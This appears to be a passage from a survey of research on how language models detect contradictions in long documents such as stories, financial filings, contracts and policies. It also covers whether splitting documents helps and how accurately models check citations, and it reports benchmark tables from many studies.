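Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B using several prompting methods. In their own method, redact-and-retry, the model names the sentences it finds inconsistent, a program deletes them, and the model reads the remaining text. This repeats until the model finds no more, and then it chooses the most convincing sentences from all those it named. The deletions are meant to help the model find what it overlooked, unlike those in evidence ablation.

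Redact-and-retry identified the right sentences more reliably than the alternatives, but no method was clearly best at deciding whether a document was inconsistent at all. Redact-and-retry could hardly have improved that decision, because it keeps the model's first yes-or-no verdict and stops if the model finds nothing to delete on its first reading. Asking Llama to criticise its own answer reduced false alarms but made it miss many more contradictions.

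### Plot holes in short and longer stories

ContraDoc's documents are fairly short. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) compared two lengths directly, using plot holes in stories. To make a plot hole, they had a language model pick a fact from a story's first act and rewrite the whole story with that fact reversed. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people checked each result in the main set, which has 414 stories averaging 731 words. A second set has 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words. About half the stories in each set are unaltered.

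The table gives two scores. "Accuracy" is the percentage of stories the checker correctly classified as having or not having a plot hole. "Located" also required the checker, when a story had a plot hole, to identify a sentence that contains the error and a sentence that it contradicts.

| Checker | Short, accuracy | Short, located | Longer, accuracy | Longer, located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no error" | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
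| GPT-4o, step by step | 64 | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73 | 66 | 54 | 37 |
| o1, medium effort | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62 | 53 | 56 | 42 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63 | 47 | 45 | 7 |
| English students | 76 | 68 | not tested | not tested |

The longer stories have 3.7 times as many words and so roughly 14 times as many pairs of sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed at the students' level on the shorter stories but little better than guessing on the longer ones. On the longer stories, only o1 and GPT-4 Turbo beat a program that never reports anything, by one or two points.

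The low scores must be partly due to sound stories being wrongly flagged. A checker that missed every plot hole but cleared every sound story would score 51, like the program in the first row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35, so it must have wrongly flagged at least three in ten of the sound fairy tales. With high effort, o3-mini must have flagged at least 85% of them.

Ahuja and colleagues examined these false alarms in the shorter stories. Models took a character's bluff for an inconsistency, miscounted the characters who were still alive, and objected to magic in fairy tales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction in a story where a character says he won't try any suit more than once and then tries on several suits. The students rarely made such mistakes, but they overlooked details. As a result, they found fewer plot holes than the best models but were right more often when they reported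 one.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 55 to 66 on the short stories with longer reasoning, but o1 scored about the same at every level of effort. Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high increased its reasoning from under 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to over 5,000, but its location score fell from 52 to 47. The researchers noticed that reasoning models often made a wrong guess and then kept building on it.

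Comparing every pair of sentences isn't enough to find contradictions reliably. Ahuja and colleagues ran a small entailment classifier over all the pairs in each story. Its accuracy was 53%, and its location score was 4 out of 100. Many sentences seem contradictory only out of context. "The dragon is in a year-long sleep" seems incompatible with "The dragon chases the prince", unless the story says in between that the prince's brothers woke the dragon. Claude 3.5 Haiku created this plot hole when it summarised such a story and left out the waking. A checker therefore has to find the conflicting pair and confirm that no other sentence resolves the conflict.

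### Financial reports and prospectuses

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests much longer documents. Its benchmark, FinED-Bench, has 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 errors that GPT-4o inserted and experts checked. The errors range from impossible dates, such as 30 February, to clauses that contradict each other, but most are not contradictions. A checker has to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

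GPT-4o had the highest F1 score of the models tested, 48.3, compared with 63.6 for people. The human score is a modest standard because it comes from two second-year finance students who read 100 of the documents. GPT-4o found a larger share of the errors than the students did in all three of the benchmark's main categories, but it scored lower because only 38% of its reports were correct, compared with about 84% of the students' reports.

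The next table covers the four error types that are contradictions. "Found" is the share of inserted errors that a model reported, and "correct" is the share of its reports that were right.

| Type of contradiction | GPT-4o, found (%) | GPT-4o, correct (%) | Qwen3-14B, found (%) | Qwen3-14B, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 80.0 | 38.9 | 33.5 | 73.9 |
| Statements | 67.7 | 31.9 | 20.7 | 49.4 |
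| Figures | 60.0 | 9.5 | 23.2 | 17.6 |
| Clauses | 43.4 | 56.8 | 16.9 | 52.2 |

Qwen3-14B, a small reasoning model, missed most of the contradictions. GPT-4o found most of them, except those between clauses, but only about one in ten of its reports of conflicting figures was correct. Some of the reports counted as false did point to a real error, but the model got no credit because it gave the wrong error type. Others may come from the model's own knowledge. For example, GPT-4o marked 2025 as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's latest results, perhaps because its training data ended before then.

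Scores fell sharply for longer document types. The best F1 score of any model was about 58 for stock research reports and 60 for industry reports, both of which are short. It was 45 for tender announcements, 29 for legal documents, 17 for company bylaws, 15 for listing prospectuses and 9.5 for bond prospectuses. He and colleagues conclude that length severely reduces performance.

These documents also differ in more than length. The researchers inserted different errors in different types of document, with more conflicting clauses and ambiguous wording in contracts and legal texts. GPT-4o found none of the ambiguous wording in any document. Regulatory documents were an exception to the trend, with a score of 50. The lowest scores also seem to come from a separate set of 24 very long documents with only 83 errors.

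The F1 score would fall with length even if a checker read every page equally well. The main set has 4.2 errors per document in about 4,500 words, and the set of very long documents has 3.5 in about 71,500 words. If a checker found every error but also raised one false alarm per 1,000 words, about 48% of its reports would be correct in an average document from the main set, but only about 5% in an average very long one. So part of the drop probably reflects how rare the errors are in a long document. An editor has the same problem, since real prospectuses presumably have few contradictions per page too.

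The models were old by the time the study appeared. The newest, GPT-5, was tested only on a small English set of 56 documents with 198 errors. It found half of the errors, and 57% of its reports were correct, which was the best score on that set. This result includes no separate figure for contradictions, and He and colleagues report no human score for comparison.

### Altered contracts

False alarms are an even bigger problem in CLAUSE, a benchmark of more than 7,500 altered contracts. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used a language model to introduce five kinds of flaw, including omissions, misused terms and direct inconsistencies. Each kind has one version that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with the law. People checked a quarter of the alterations and accepted nearly 99% of the ones they checked.

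In the simplest task, models had to say whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The table shows the results for direct inconsistencies within commercial contracts. The figures in the last column follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which also imply that about half of the contracts were unaltered.

| Model | Altered contracts flagged (%) | Unaltered contracts flagged (%) |
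|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52 | 83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 95 |

Choudhury and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Flash first for its F1 score of about 63, but a program that flagged every contract would score about 66. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught nine in ten of the altered contracts only because it flagged almost every contract.

Three of the four models flagged unaltered contracts more often than altered ones, which is odd because an altered contract should have any flaws that the original had, plus a new one. Some unintended difference between the two groups may have influenced the models, so these figures are poor evidence of how well the models read contracts. The task mainly shows that they couldn't tell a sound contract from a faulty one, though Choudhury and colleagues may be right to conclude that models often miss subtle errors.

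In a harder task, models had to point out the faulty passages and explain them. Adding one worked example to the prompt made models miss fewer flaws but report more flaws that weren't there. Other models rated the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but only about 2 for completeness.

Sami and colleagues got a similar result with personnel policies. When they asked two models to find the contradictions in a whole policy document, the models found over 90% of them, but fewer than 14% of the models' reports were correct.

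Whether a checker misses contradictions or invents them depends partly on the model and the instructions. An instruction to identify all contradictions implies that there are some. A model influenced by this implication will report whatever looks most suspicious, and a long document nearly always contains something that looks suspicious.

### Retrieved documents that disagree

Contradictions can also occur between documents. Many chatbots use *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the user's question. If the search returns a health agency's report and a manufacturer's press release with different figures, the model may have to detect the difference before it can answer properly.

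Gokul and colleagues tested this with 1,867 sets of documents, 63% of which contained a contradiction. The contradictions were within one document, between two, or *conditional*, meaning that two documents conflict only when a third is taken into account. For example, one document might say that the Smiths always spend their winter holiday in the tropics, and another that they ski every winter. Both could be true, unless a third document says that they take only one holiday a year.

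Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning performed best. It flagged 57% of the sets that contained a contradiction, and 95% of its reports were correct. Unlike the models that read contracts, it missed many contradictions but raised few false alarms. Without step-by-step reasoning, it flagged only 30%. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step instead lowered its rate from 54% to 20%.

Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to detect. Claude 3 Sonnet, reasoning step by step, caught 83% of these but only 45% of contradictions within a single document. Llama 3.3 70B, answering directly, caught 89% of those between documents and 33% of those within one. Gokul and colleagues suggest models are better at comparing separate documents than at checking one for consistency. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it asked whether "the documents" contained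 conflicting information, which a model could take to mean conflicts between them.

Two human experts checked a sample of the contradictions. They recognised 84 of the 100 that were within one document or between two, but only 17 of the 40 conditional ones. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that the contradictions are subtle. Tan and colleagues cite psychological research from the early 1990s showing that readers often miss contradictions in unfamiliar texts, particularly when the conflicting statements are far apart.

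But some of the 40 may not have been contradictions. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote them, and the researchers acknowledge they had no system of quality control. In one of their published examples, the first two documents are identical and describe an artist called David C. The third says he devotes all his time to his work. Nothing in the three documents conflicts. An expert or a model that found no contradiction here would be right, but the scoring would count the model's answer as a miss. The figure of 17 in 40 is therefore weak evidence about human ability, and the models' scores on conditional contradictions are equally doubtful.

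### Irrelevant text and the position of evidence

Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of document type by keeping the evidence the same and adding irrelevant text around it. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test five open models. Each model received a claim and the sentences that support or refute it, with those sentences placed at 11 different points in an encyclopaedia article about llamas. The whole text was between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens long.

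The table shows results for FEVEROUS, a collection of claims about Wikipedia articles. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The last three columns give each model's lowest accuracy across the four lengths.

| Model | No evidence (%) | Evidence alone (%) | Evidence at the start (%) | Evidence in the middle (%) | Evidence at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62 | 82 | 69 | 52 | 67 |
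| Llama 3.1 70B | 62 | 82 | 83 | 71 | 79 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 82 | 80 | 76 | 70 |

Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the evidence in the middle of the longest text than with no evidence. The irrelevant text must have done more than hide the evidence, since the model could still have judged the claim from its training. Llama 3.1 70B was much steadier, but its accuracy fell to 64% when the evidence was 70% of the way through a text of 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-32B varied least on average across the four lengths. Its weakest results were often at 4,096 tokens rather than at the longest length, so accuracy doesn't fall steadily as a text gets longer.

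Bernardelle and colleagues compare this pattern with the "lost in the middle" effect, which earlier researchers had found in question answering. Models answered best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of a long prompt. Bernardelle and colleagues also saw the effect in some of their models. Qwen3-14B scored 22.7 for errors in the first third of a document, 13.1 in the middle and 20.6 in the last third. GPT-3.5, however, did best in the middle.

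These experiments place one piece of evidence at a time, but a contradiction involves two passages that could be anywhere in the text. Gokul and colleagues found little sign that contradictions are harder to detect when the conflicting passages are far apart. Most of their models did as well or slightly better when the conflicting documents were far apart in the prompt. Claude 3 Sonnet was 18.8 points more accurate with the documents far apart when it answered directly, but the difference almost vanished when it reasoned step by step. The amount of conflicting text had a modest effect. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 61.8% when the conflicting passage had at most 50 words to 53.4% when it had more than 150. Most models also detected conflicts about a document's main point more readily than conflicts about a minor detail, and footnotes and tables in long reports usually contain minor details.

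### What could cause the failures?

He et al. explain the position effect by analogy with human memory, which favours the first and last items in a list. They suggest that a model keeps returning to the beginning as it builds an understanding of the text, while the end is closest to where it starts to answer. This describes the pattern more than it identifies a tested cause. It also can't explain why models report so many contradictions that don't exist.

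A more general explanation is that long documents contain too many pairs of passages to compare. A model that answers immediately can't work through them. A model that reasons first could in principle, but its reasoning would soon become too long. At 20 tokens per comparison, checking every pair of sentences in a 38-sentence document would take about 14,000 tokens, and checking every pair of the 1,755 policy clauses would take about 31 million. Reasoning models therefore have to examine only a few suspicious passages, and if they pick the wrong ones, further reasoning doesn't help. That fits what Ahuja and colleagues saw in the plot-hole experiment. In the financial documents, where many errors are visible within a sentence or two, reasoning helped much more, raising Qwen3-14B's overall score from 27.2 to 43.2.

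Training may also play a part. Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) observe in *GoLongRL* that developers usually train models for long texts with tasks that involve looking something up. In these tasks the model knows what it is searching for, which it doesn't when checking for contradictions. Lv and colleagues built a more varied collection of 22,965 training examples, but over 90% of them come from four types of task, mostly about finding or calculating a specific answer. The examples about consistency belong to a group that makes up only 1.6%.

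Training on this collection raised the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, from 60.1 to 69.8 on a set of long-text tests. That brought it level with much larger open models from 2025, so training can remove at least some of the difficulty with long texts. Because the averages cover many skills, they don't show how much better the model became at finding contradictions. It is also unclear how well the leading models of late 2026 find them, because none of these studies had one of those models check a whole document.

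## Does splitting a long document into parts help?

Splitting a long document gives a checker fewer passages to compare at a time. Bernardelle and colleagues found that accuracy tends to fall as more text surrounds the evidence, so a checker should judge ten pages better than sixty. But splitting also separates passages that a reader needs to see together.

If six checkers each read ten pages of the health agency's 60-page report, none of them sees both the statement on page 4 about the participants' ages and the table on page 51 that conflicts with it. But if page 20 explains that the table comes from a second trial, the report is consistent, and a checker that saw only pages 4 and 51 would raise a false alarm. A part might also begin "They were excluded from this analysis" without saying who "they" were.

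If two passages are each equally likely to be anywhere in a document, splitting it into *k* equal parts separates them with probability 1 − 1/*k*. With six parts, it separates them five times in six.

### Three places to lose accuracy

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, express the trade-off as a product:

share of ideal score kept = *task* × *merging* × *reading*

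Each factor lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of the ideal score that remains after one kind of loss. *Task* covers the loss from splitting the document, which can occur even if models handle every part perfectly. *Merging* covers the loss when a model combines the partial results, and *reading* covers the loss from mistakes models make within their parts. If each factor is 0.9, multiplying them leaves about 73% of the ideal score. Smaller parts improve the reading factor but usually worsen the task factor.

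Xu and colleagues prove that, beyond some length, splitting a text works better than having a single reader take in all of it, provided the single reader's losses grow faster than the length of the text and the losses from each part stay bounded. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so their experiments are more informative. On texts of 128,000 tokens, splitting helped models answer questions, write summaries and find items such as the second smallest number in a long list. It didn't help them name a masked character in a script, where the clues are spread over the whole dialogue. Letting neighbouring parts overlap by 1,000 tokens made little difference, presumably because an overlap only helps with passages close to a cut.

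The number task shows how merging can go wrong. If each model returns only the second smallest number in its part, the combined answer may be wrong, because the two smallest numbers in the whole list could be in the same part. Each model has to return its two smallest numbers. Similarly, a model checking one part of a document for contradictions has to pass on facts that might conflict with something elsewhere, such as "everyone in the trial was over 65". A report that its ten pages contain no contradictions is useless for finding conflicts with other parts.

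The models in these experiments, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, date from 2024. Newer models handle long texts better, so a document probably has to be longer now before splitting it helps.

### One document, five readers

In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) tested what happens when a system splits a document among several copies of a model. The four test documents were a fund prospectus, a licence agreement and two technical specifications, each with four contradictions between distant sections. For example, one clause of the licence agreement sent all disputes to arbitration, while another sent disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo.

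Either one copy of the model read the whole document, or five copies each reviewed their own sections with no information about the other copies. The system then combined the five reviews into one report. Nine of the ten models tested found 62% to 79% of the contradictions when one copy read the whole document, and 0% to 26% when five copies each reviewed part of it. The tenth, Llama 3.3 70B, found hardly any even with the whole document.

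The instructions in this experiment mistakenly told the five copies to review sections of a generic specification, which didn't match the sections of the real documents. Fukui corrected the assignments and repeated the test on two of the documents with Claude Opus 4.7, without extended reasoning. The test used eight contradictions, with ten attempts at each. The model found the contradiction in 70 of 80 attempts when it read the whole text and in 12 of 80 when the text was divided.

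Much of this loss follows from the design, which aimed to give the two halves of each contradiction to different readers and let none of them see the whole text. Combining their reviews into one report recovered little of the loss. A model merging the reviews could in principle detect a contradiction when one mentions arbitration and another a court in Tokyo, but this rarely happened.

The study has a single author and covers only sixteen contradictions. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, decided whether each report had identified a contradiction, using an answer key and the first 8,000 characters of the report. Fukui reports false-alarm rates only for divided documents, so we can't tell how many false alarms came with the 70 correct detections. Fukui concludes that better models won't close the gap. That seems right if the readers never communicate, but a system could let them exchange facts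 or reread suspicious sections together.

### Splitting and then reuniting

CLASH, the system that Sami and colleagues built for personnel policies, divides documents much more finely, into single sentences that they call clauses. It then brings back together the clauses that might conflict. It works in five steps:

1. A language model adds a sentence of context to each clause. "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could concern holidays, overtime or purchases, so the added sentence says which requests the clause covers and whom it applies to.
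2. A program retrieves the 50 clauses closest in meaning to each clause.
3. A language model invents a statement that would contradict the clause. For a clause that bans leave in an employee's last two weeks, it writes one that allows it. The program reranks the 50 clauses and keeps the best 25.
4. GPT-5 mini screens the remaining pairs and keeps any that might plausibly conflict.
5. A stronger model judges each surviving pair, with the five clauses before and after each member of the pair.

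The reranking gives equal weight to two similarities. If *c* is the original clause, *h* the invented contradiction and *x* a retrieved clause, then

score(*x*) = ½ similarity(*c*, *x*) + ½ similarity(*h*, *x*)

The second term helps because a contradicting clause may be worded differently from the original but should resemble the invented one. For the local government's policies, the first three steps reduced about 1.5 million possible pairs to 31,000, and screening reduced these to 490. Of the 100 contradictions in the test, 92 remained after screening.

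With a university's regulations, the program retrieved a correct clause among its top 20 for 74% of contradictions without the added sentence of context and 98% with it. With the local government's policies, the sentence raised that share only from 80% to 81%, but the invented contradictions raised it further, to 88%.

The last step shows most clearly what a part can lack. In the table, "alone" means that the model saw only the two clauses.

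| Model and policies | Found, alone | False alarms, alone | Found, with context | False alarms, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, local government (100 contradictions) | 81 | 29 | 76 | 5 |
| Phi-4, local government (100) | 92 | 214 | 65 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1, university (50) | 43 | 29 | 43 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, university (50) | 40 | 46 | 41 | 44 |

Policies often state a rule in one clause and its exception in the next. Without the exception, the rule seems to contradict a clause elsewhere. Phi-4, a small model, confirmed every candidate contradiction when it was given no surrounding clauses. With those clauses included, it was much more selective, but it also rejected more real contradictions.

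Increasing the context from five clauses on either side to ten had mixed results. It raised the share of Llama 4 Maverick's reports on the university that were correct from 48% to 72%, but lowered the share of contradictions it found in the local government's policies from 69% to 62%. Letting a model search for more context itself didn't help. The best F1 score with search tools was 0.690 on the local government's policies, compared with 0.840 for GPT-5.1 with the fixed context. Sami and colleagues suggest that the model used irrelevant material in the extra text to explain conflicts away.

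### How large is CLASH's advantage?

Sami and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 reached F1 scores of 0.840 and 0.869 on the two sets of policies, and Llama 4 Maverick reached 0.921 on confidentiality agreements. They say that sentence-pair classifiers and whole-document prompting reach at most 0.340 in matched comparisons. The actual gap is somewhat smaller than the difference between these figures, because they come from different tests.

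Whole-document prompting scored between 0.201 and 0.232, but it used Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick rather than GPT-5.1. The models also received one document at a time, so the researchers counted only contradictions within a document. On those, CLASH still scored much higher, between 0.640 and 0.809, because it raised far fewer false alarms.

The classifier scored about 0.33 on the confidentiality agreements, where it had to compare every test statement with every clause. It scored 0.611 when it classified only the pairs that CLASH had selected from the local government's policies. Even a weak classifier can therefore do reasonably well if something else finds the right pairs.

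Most of the contradictions in the policies were artificial. Sami and colleagues wrote all 150 artificial ones and inserted them into real documents. The labels for the confidentiality agreements came from human annotators in an earlier project. If CLASH matched an inserted clause with the wrong real clause, the researchers usually didn't count the match as a false alarm. This is defensible because an inserted clause may conflict with more than one real clause, but it could hide some errors.

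CLASH also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's regulations and two in the US Defense Department's rules for civilian staff. One university regulation bars employees without permanent status from filing a grievance over their dismissal, while another lets them file one if the university misapplied a regulation. Another of the five concerns only the name of a form. The researchers checked all five against the source documents, but nobody knows how many other contradictions those documents contain.

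### Grouping by topic

Parts don't have to follow the order of the document. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. They used Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, so this is also the best evidence on a recent leading model.

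They extracted 405 rules and attached to each the definitions, exceptions and examples needed to interpret it. They then sorted the rules into 32 groups, each containing rules of equal authority about related behaviour. For each contradiction it reported, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied and explain why the context didn't resolve the conflict. Two reviewers decided which reports were correct. The table compares this method with simpler ones.

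| What the model received | Justification required? | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, in one prompt | No | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document, as a coding agent | No | 9 | 0 |
| Original text, section by section | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Extracted rules, section by section | Yes | 8 | 1 |
| Extracted rules, grouped by topic | No | 221 | 3 |
| Extracted rules, grouped by topic | Yes | 13 | 5 |

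In one confirmed case, one rule is that the assistant should not change any part of a text unless the user asked it to, and another is that code should run. They conflict if a user wants comments added to faulty code and asks for only the code in return. The two rules are in different sections, so checking section by section missed the conflict. The whole-document prompt included both rules, but the model reported other conflicts instead, often overlooking a nearby exception that resolved them.

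Grouping by topic without requiring a justification was not enough, since 218 of the 221 reports were wrong. The whole-document methods didn't require a justification, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their failure was due to length.

One of the five confirmed contradictions is also doubtful. One rule says the assistant "may" be polite to avoid worsening someone's worries about their appearance, and another forbids flattery. An assistant that offers no reassurance breaks neither rule. Still, the whole-document methods found none of the other four.

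In Fukui's study, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 found most contradictions by reading the whole text. The results probably differ because Fukui planted four direct conflicts in each document, while the Model Spec has a few subtle ones among hundreds of rules.

### When a sentence depends on the one before

Splitting the text being checked can also obscure its meaning. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Its body is made of titanium", from an answer about two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite. The product specifications list a titanium body for the Stellar Pro and an aluminium one for the Orbit Lite. The claim is therefore correct only if "its" refers to the Stellar Pro, and a checker needs the answer's earlier sentences to tell which phone is meant.

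Their checker, Llama 3.1 8B with further training, reads those earlier sentences along with the source. They tested it on sentences of this kind from summaries of city council meetings. A verdict counted only if the model also correctly judged a version of the sentence with the reference spelled out, which reduced the credit for lucky guesses. The checker's average F1 across supported and unsupported sentences was 92.2, compared with 89.9 for GPT-4.1 and 79.7 for the best other small checker.

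The context explains only part of this lead. When Yin and colleagues removed the earlier sentences in both training and testing, the score fell to 88.6, still well above the scores of the other small checkers. Better training data may explain the rest. The test labels came from four language models that agreed with one another, and people agreed with 118 of the 120 labels in a sample.

Splitting the answer can still help if each sentence keeps its context. When Yin and colleagues' checker judged three-sentence news summaries one sentence at a time instead of as a whole, its average accuracy on supported and unsupported summaries rose from 64% to 69%.

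### Reading 32,000 tokens at once

Reading the full source is more practical for checking a single claim than for finding contradictions throughout a document, because it takes less searching. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a small, fast checker that reads up to 32,000 tokens and marks the unsupported words in an answer. They compared it with a checker limited to 8,000 tokens on 337 answers about documents that averaged 17,500 tokens. They had inserted errors into half of the answers.

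The checker with the longer limit caught 55% of the unsupported material, compared with 6% for the 8,000-token checker, and its F1 score was 0.50 compared with 0.10. Liu and colleagues argue that checking in parts often fails, but they didn't test that. In 95% of cases, the 8,000-token checker received only part of the document. A fair test of splitting would have given it every part in turn.

This checker accepted almost every claim, and when a checker is that lenient, missing source text leads to false acceptances. With a strict checker, cutting off the source should produce false alarms instead, because the checker should flag any claim it can't find evidence for.

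Reading more text at once didn't solve the problem of using information that is far apart. Judging by its F1 and detection rate, less than half of what the 32,000-token checker flagged was unsupported. In a separate test, the underlying model could reliably use information roughly 2,000 tokens away but struggled beyond 4,000. On short documents, the checker did slightly worse than an existing one with an 8,000-token limit.

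*ChunkRank* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison, though it tested answering questions rather than checking claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each document either in a single call or in parts. Splitting documents that fit within the model's limit gave no advantage in accuracy or cost. Reading the whole document worked better for questions that required combining facts, but this test split documents of about 1,300 tokens into 256-token pieces, far smaller than most users would need.

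Some systems use both approaches. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, divide a source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which makes 31 overlapping passages in all. A small entailment classifier compares each claim with every passage, and the score is

highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

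This avoids choosing one size, and the method beat other small checkers on three of four collections. However, a passage separated from its exception can still determine the verdict. If the whole source supports a claim with a probability of 0.90 but one fragment seems to contradict it with a probability of 0.95, the score is negative and the system flags the claim.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a safer order, in which a model first checks the claim against small overlapping parts, then makes a final judgment using the full context. Even if no single part establishes the claim, two of them may establish it together.

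### What to split and what to keep together

A model checking a single claim should start by reading the whole source if it fits comfortably within the model's context limit. Splitting helps when the source is very long or when the checker has to search for contradictions that nobody has pointed out. Even then, the parts should be used to find relevant passages, and a model should make the final judgment with those passages side by side.

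In the vaccine report, the system has to judge the sentence on page 4 together with the table on page 51. It also needs the name of the trial the sentence describes, the table's caption and footnotes, and the explanation on page 20 that the table comes from a second trial. If either passage contains a pronoun, the system needs the sentence that says what the pronoun refers to. Adding neighbouring text would catch an exception in the next sentence but not one 31 pages away, so the system also has to search for definitions and exceptions that apply to either passage.

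The best part size depends on the model and the documents. Xu and colleagues found that trying several sizes on five to ten sample documents usually identified the best size or one nearly as good. For a checker, the sample should include consistent documents as well as faulty ones, because a size that finds more contradictions may also separate more rules from their exceptions.

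## How accurate are models at checking citations?

Suppose a review article cites a health agency's report for the claim that a vaccine reduces hospital stays in adults of all ages. An editor needs to know whether the report exists, is about the vaccine, and supports the claim. The first two are true here, but the agency said only that the vaccine "may reduce" hospital stays in adults over 65. A reader who follows the link and sees the agency's name will probably not check further.

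A simple program can usually tell whether a web page exists by requesting it, although a paywall may block the request. Judging whether the page is on topic and whether it supports the claim takes a person or a language model. Topic is easier to judge because shared vocabulary is a good guide to it but a poor guide to support. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a collection of scientific claims, the claims shared almost as many words with passages that refuted them as with passages that supported them.

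### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked the three questions separately about reports by 14 models, which had searched the web to answer research questions. A program paired each cited sentence with its link, and an LLM judge then assessed whether the linked page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence. The table shows, for six of the models, the percentage of citations that passed each test.

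| Model that wrote the report | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, over 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that a model with many pages to combine mixes up which fact came from which page.

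The support figures may be too low. If a passage had one citation at the end, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, though the writer may have meant it only for the last sentence. When uncertain, the judge also had to count a claim as unsupported, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts, so the low scores could come partly from the judge.

### How well do models recognise support?

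*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate at checking citations in answers from Microsoft's New Bing. However, GPT-4 had also written those answers, and the paper cautioned against reading too much into the result.

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven collections of claims with cited evidence. Half of the claims were supported, and models were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on about 13,000 examples, scored 78 on the collections those examples came from and 82 on the others. GPT-4 without fine-tuning scored 73 and 79, no better than some much smaller models.

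Li and colleagues then examined 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made without the further training. In 66% of them, the model had missed or misread a detail, or had failed to draw a simple inference. For example, it accepted the claim that a man became a traitor, based on evidence that he "fell out of favor with the regime". Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had seen the whole web page while the model saw only an extract, which casts doubt on some of the labels.

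The best-known collection of this kind is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 sets of claims and documents. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a sample of it after correcting the labels. With nine worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o1 had a macro-F1 of 85.4, while MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, had 82.0. The difference was much larger on CoverBench, a separate set of claims that need more complex reasoning, where o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck 59.3. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

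FACTS Grounding, which is sometimes mentioned alongside these tests, measures how accurately models base their answers on a supplied document. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) introduced the test. According to The Decoder, the documents run to 32,000 tokens, and several LLM judges score each answer. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro came first across four tests of factual accuracy, with 69.0% on this one. That score measures Gemini 3 Pro's own answers and doesn't show how often the judges, which do the checking, were right.

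In a more recent study of checkers, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) prepared one long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and introduced errors into about 60% of its cited claims. One altered claim was that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, citing a calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums, so the citation is on topic but doesn't support the claim.

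Eight models judged the report's 624 pairs of claims and citations. The table gives each model's F1 scores for identifying which citations were on topic and which supported their claims. The last column shows the probable range of each support score.

| Judge | On topic | Supports the claim | 95% interval for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.750 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.65–0.79 |
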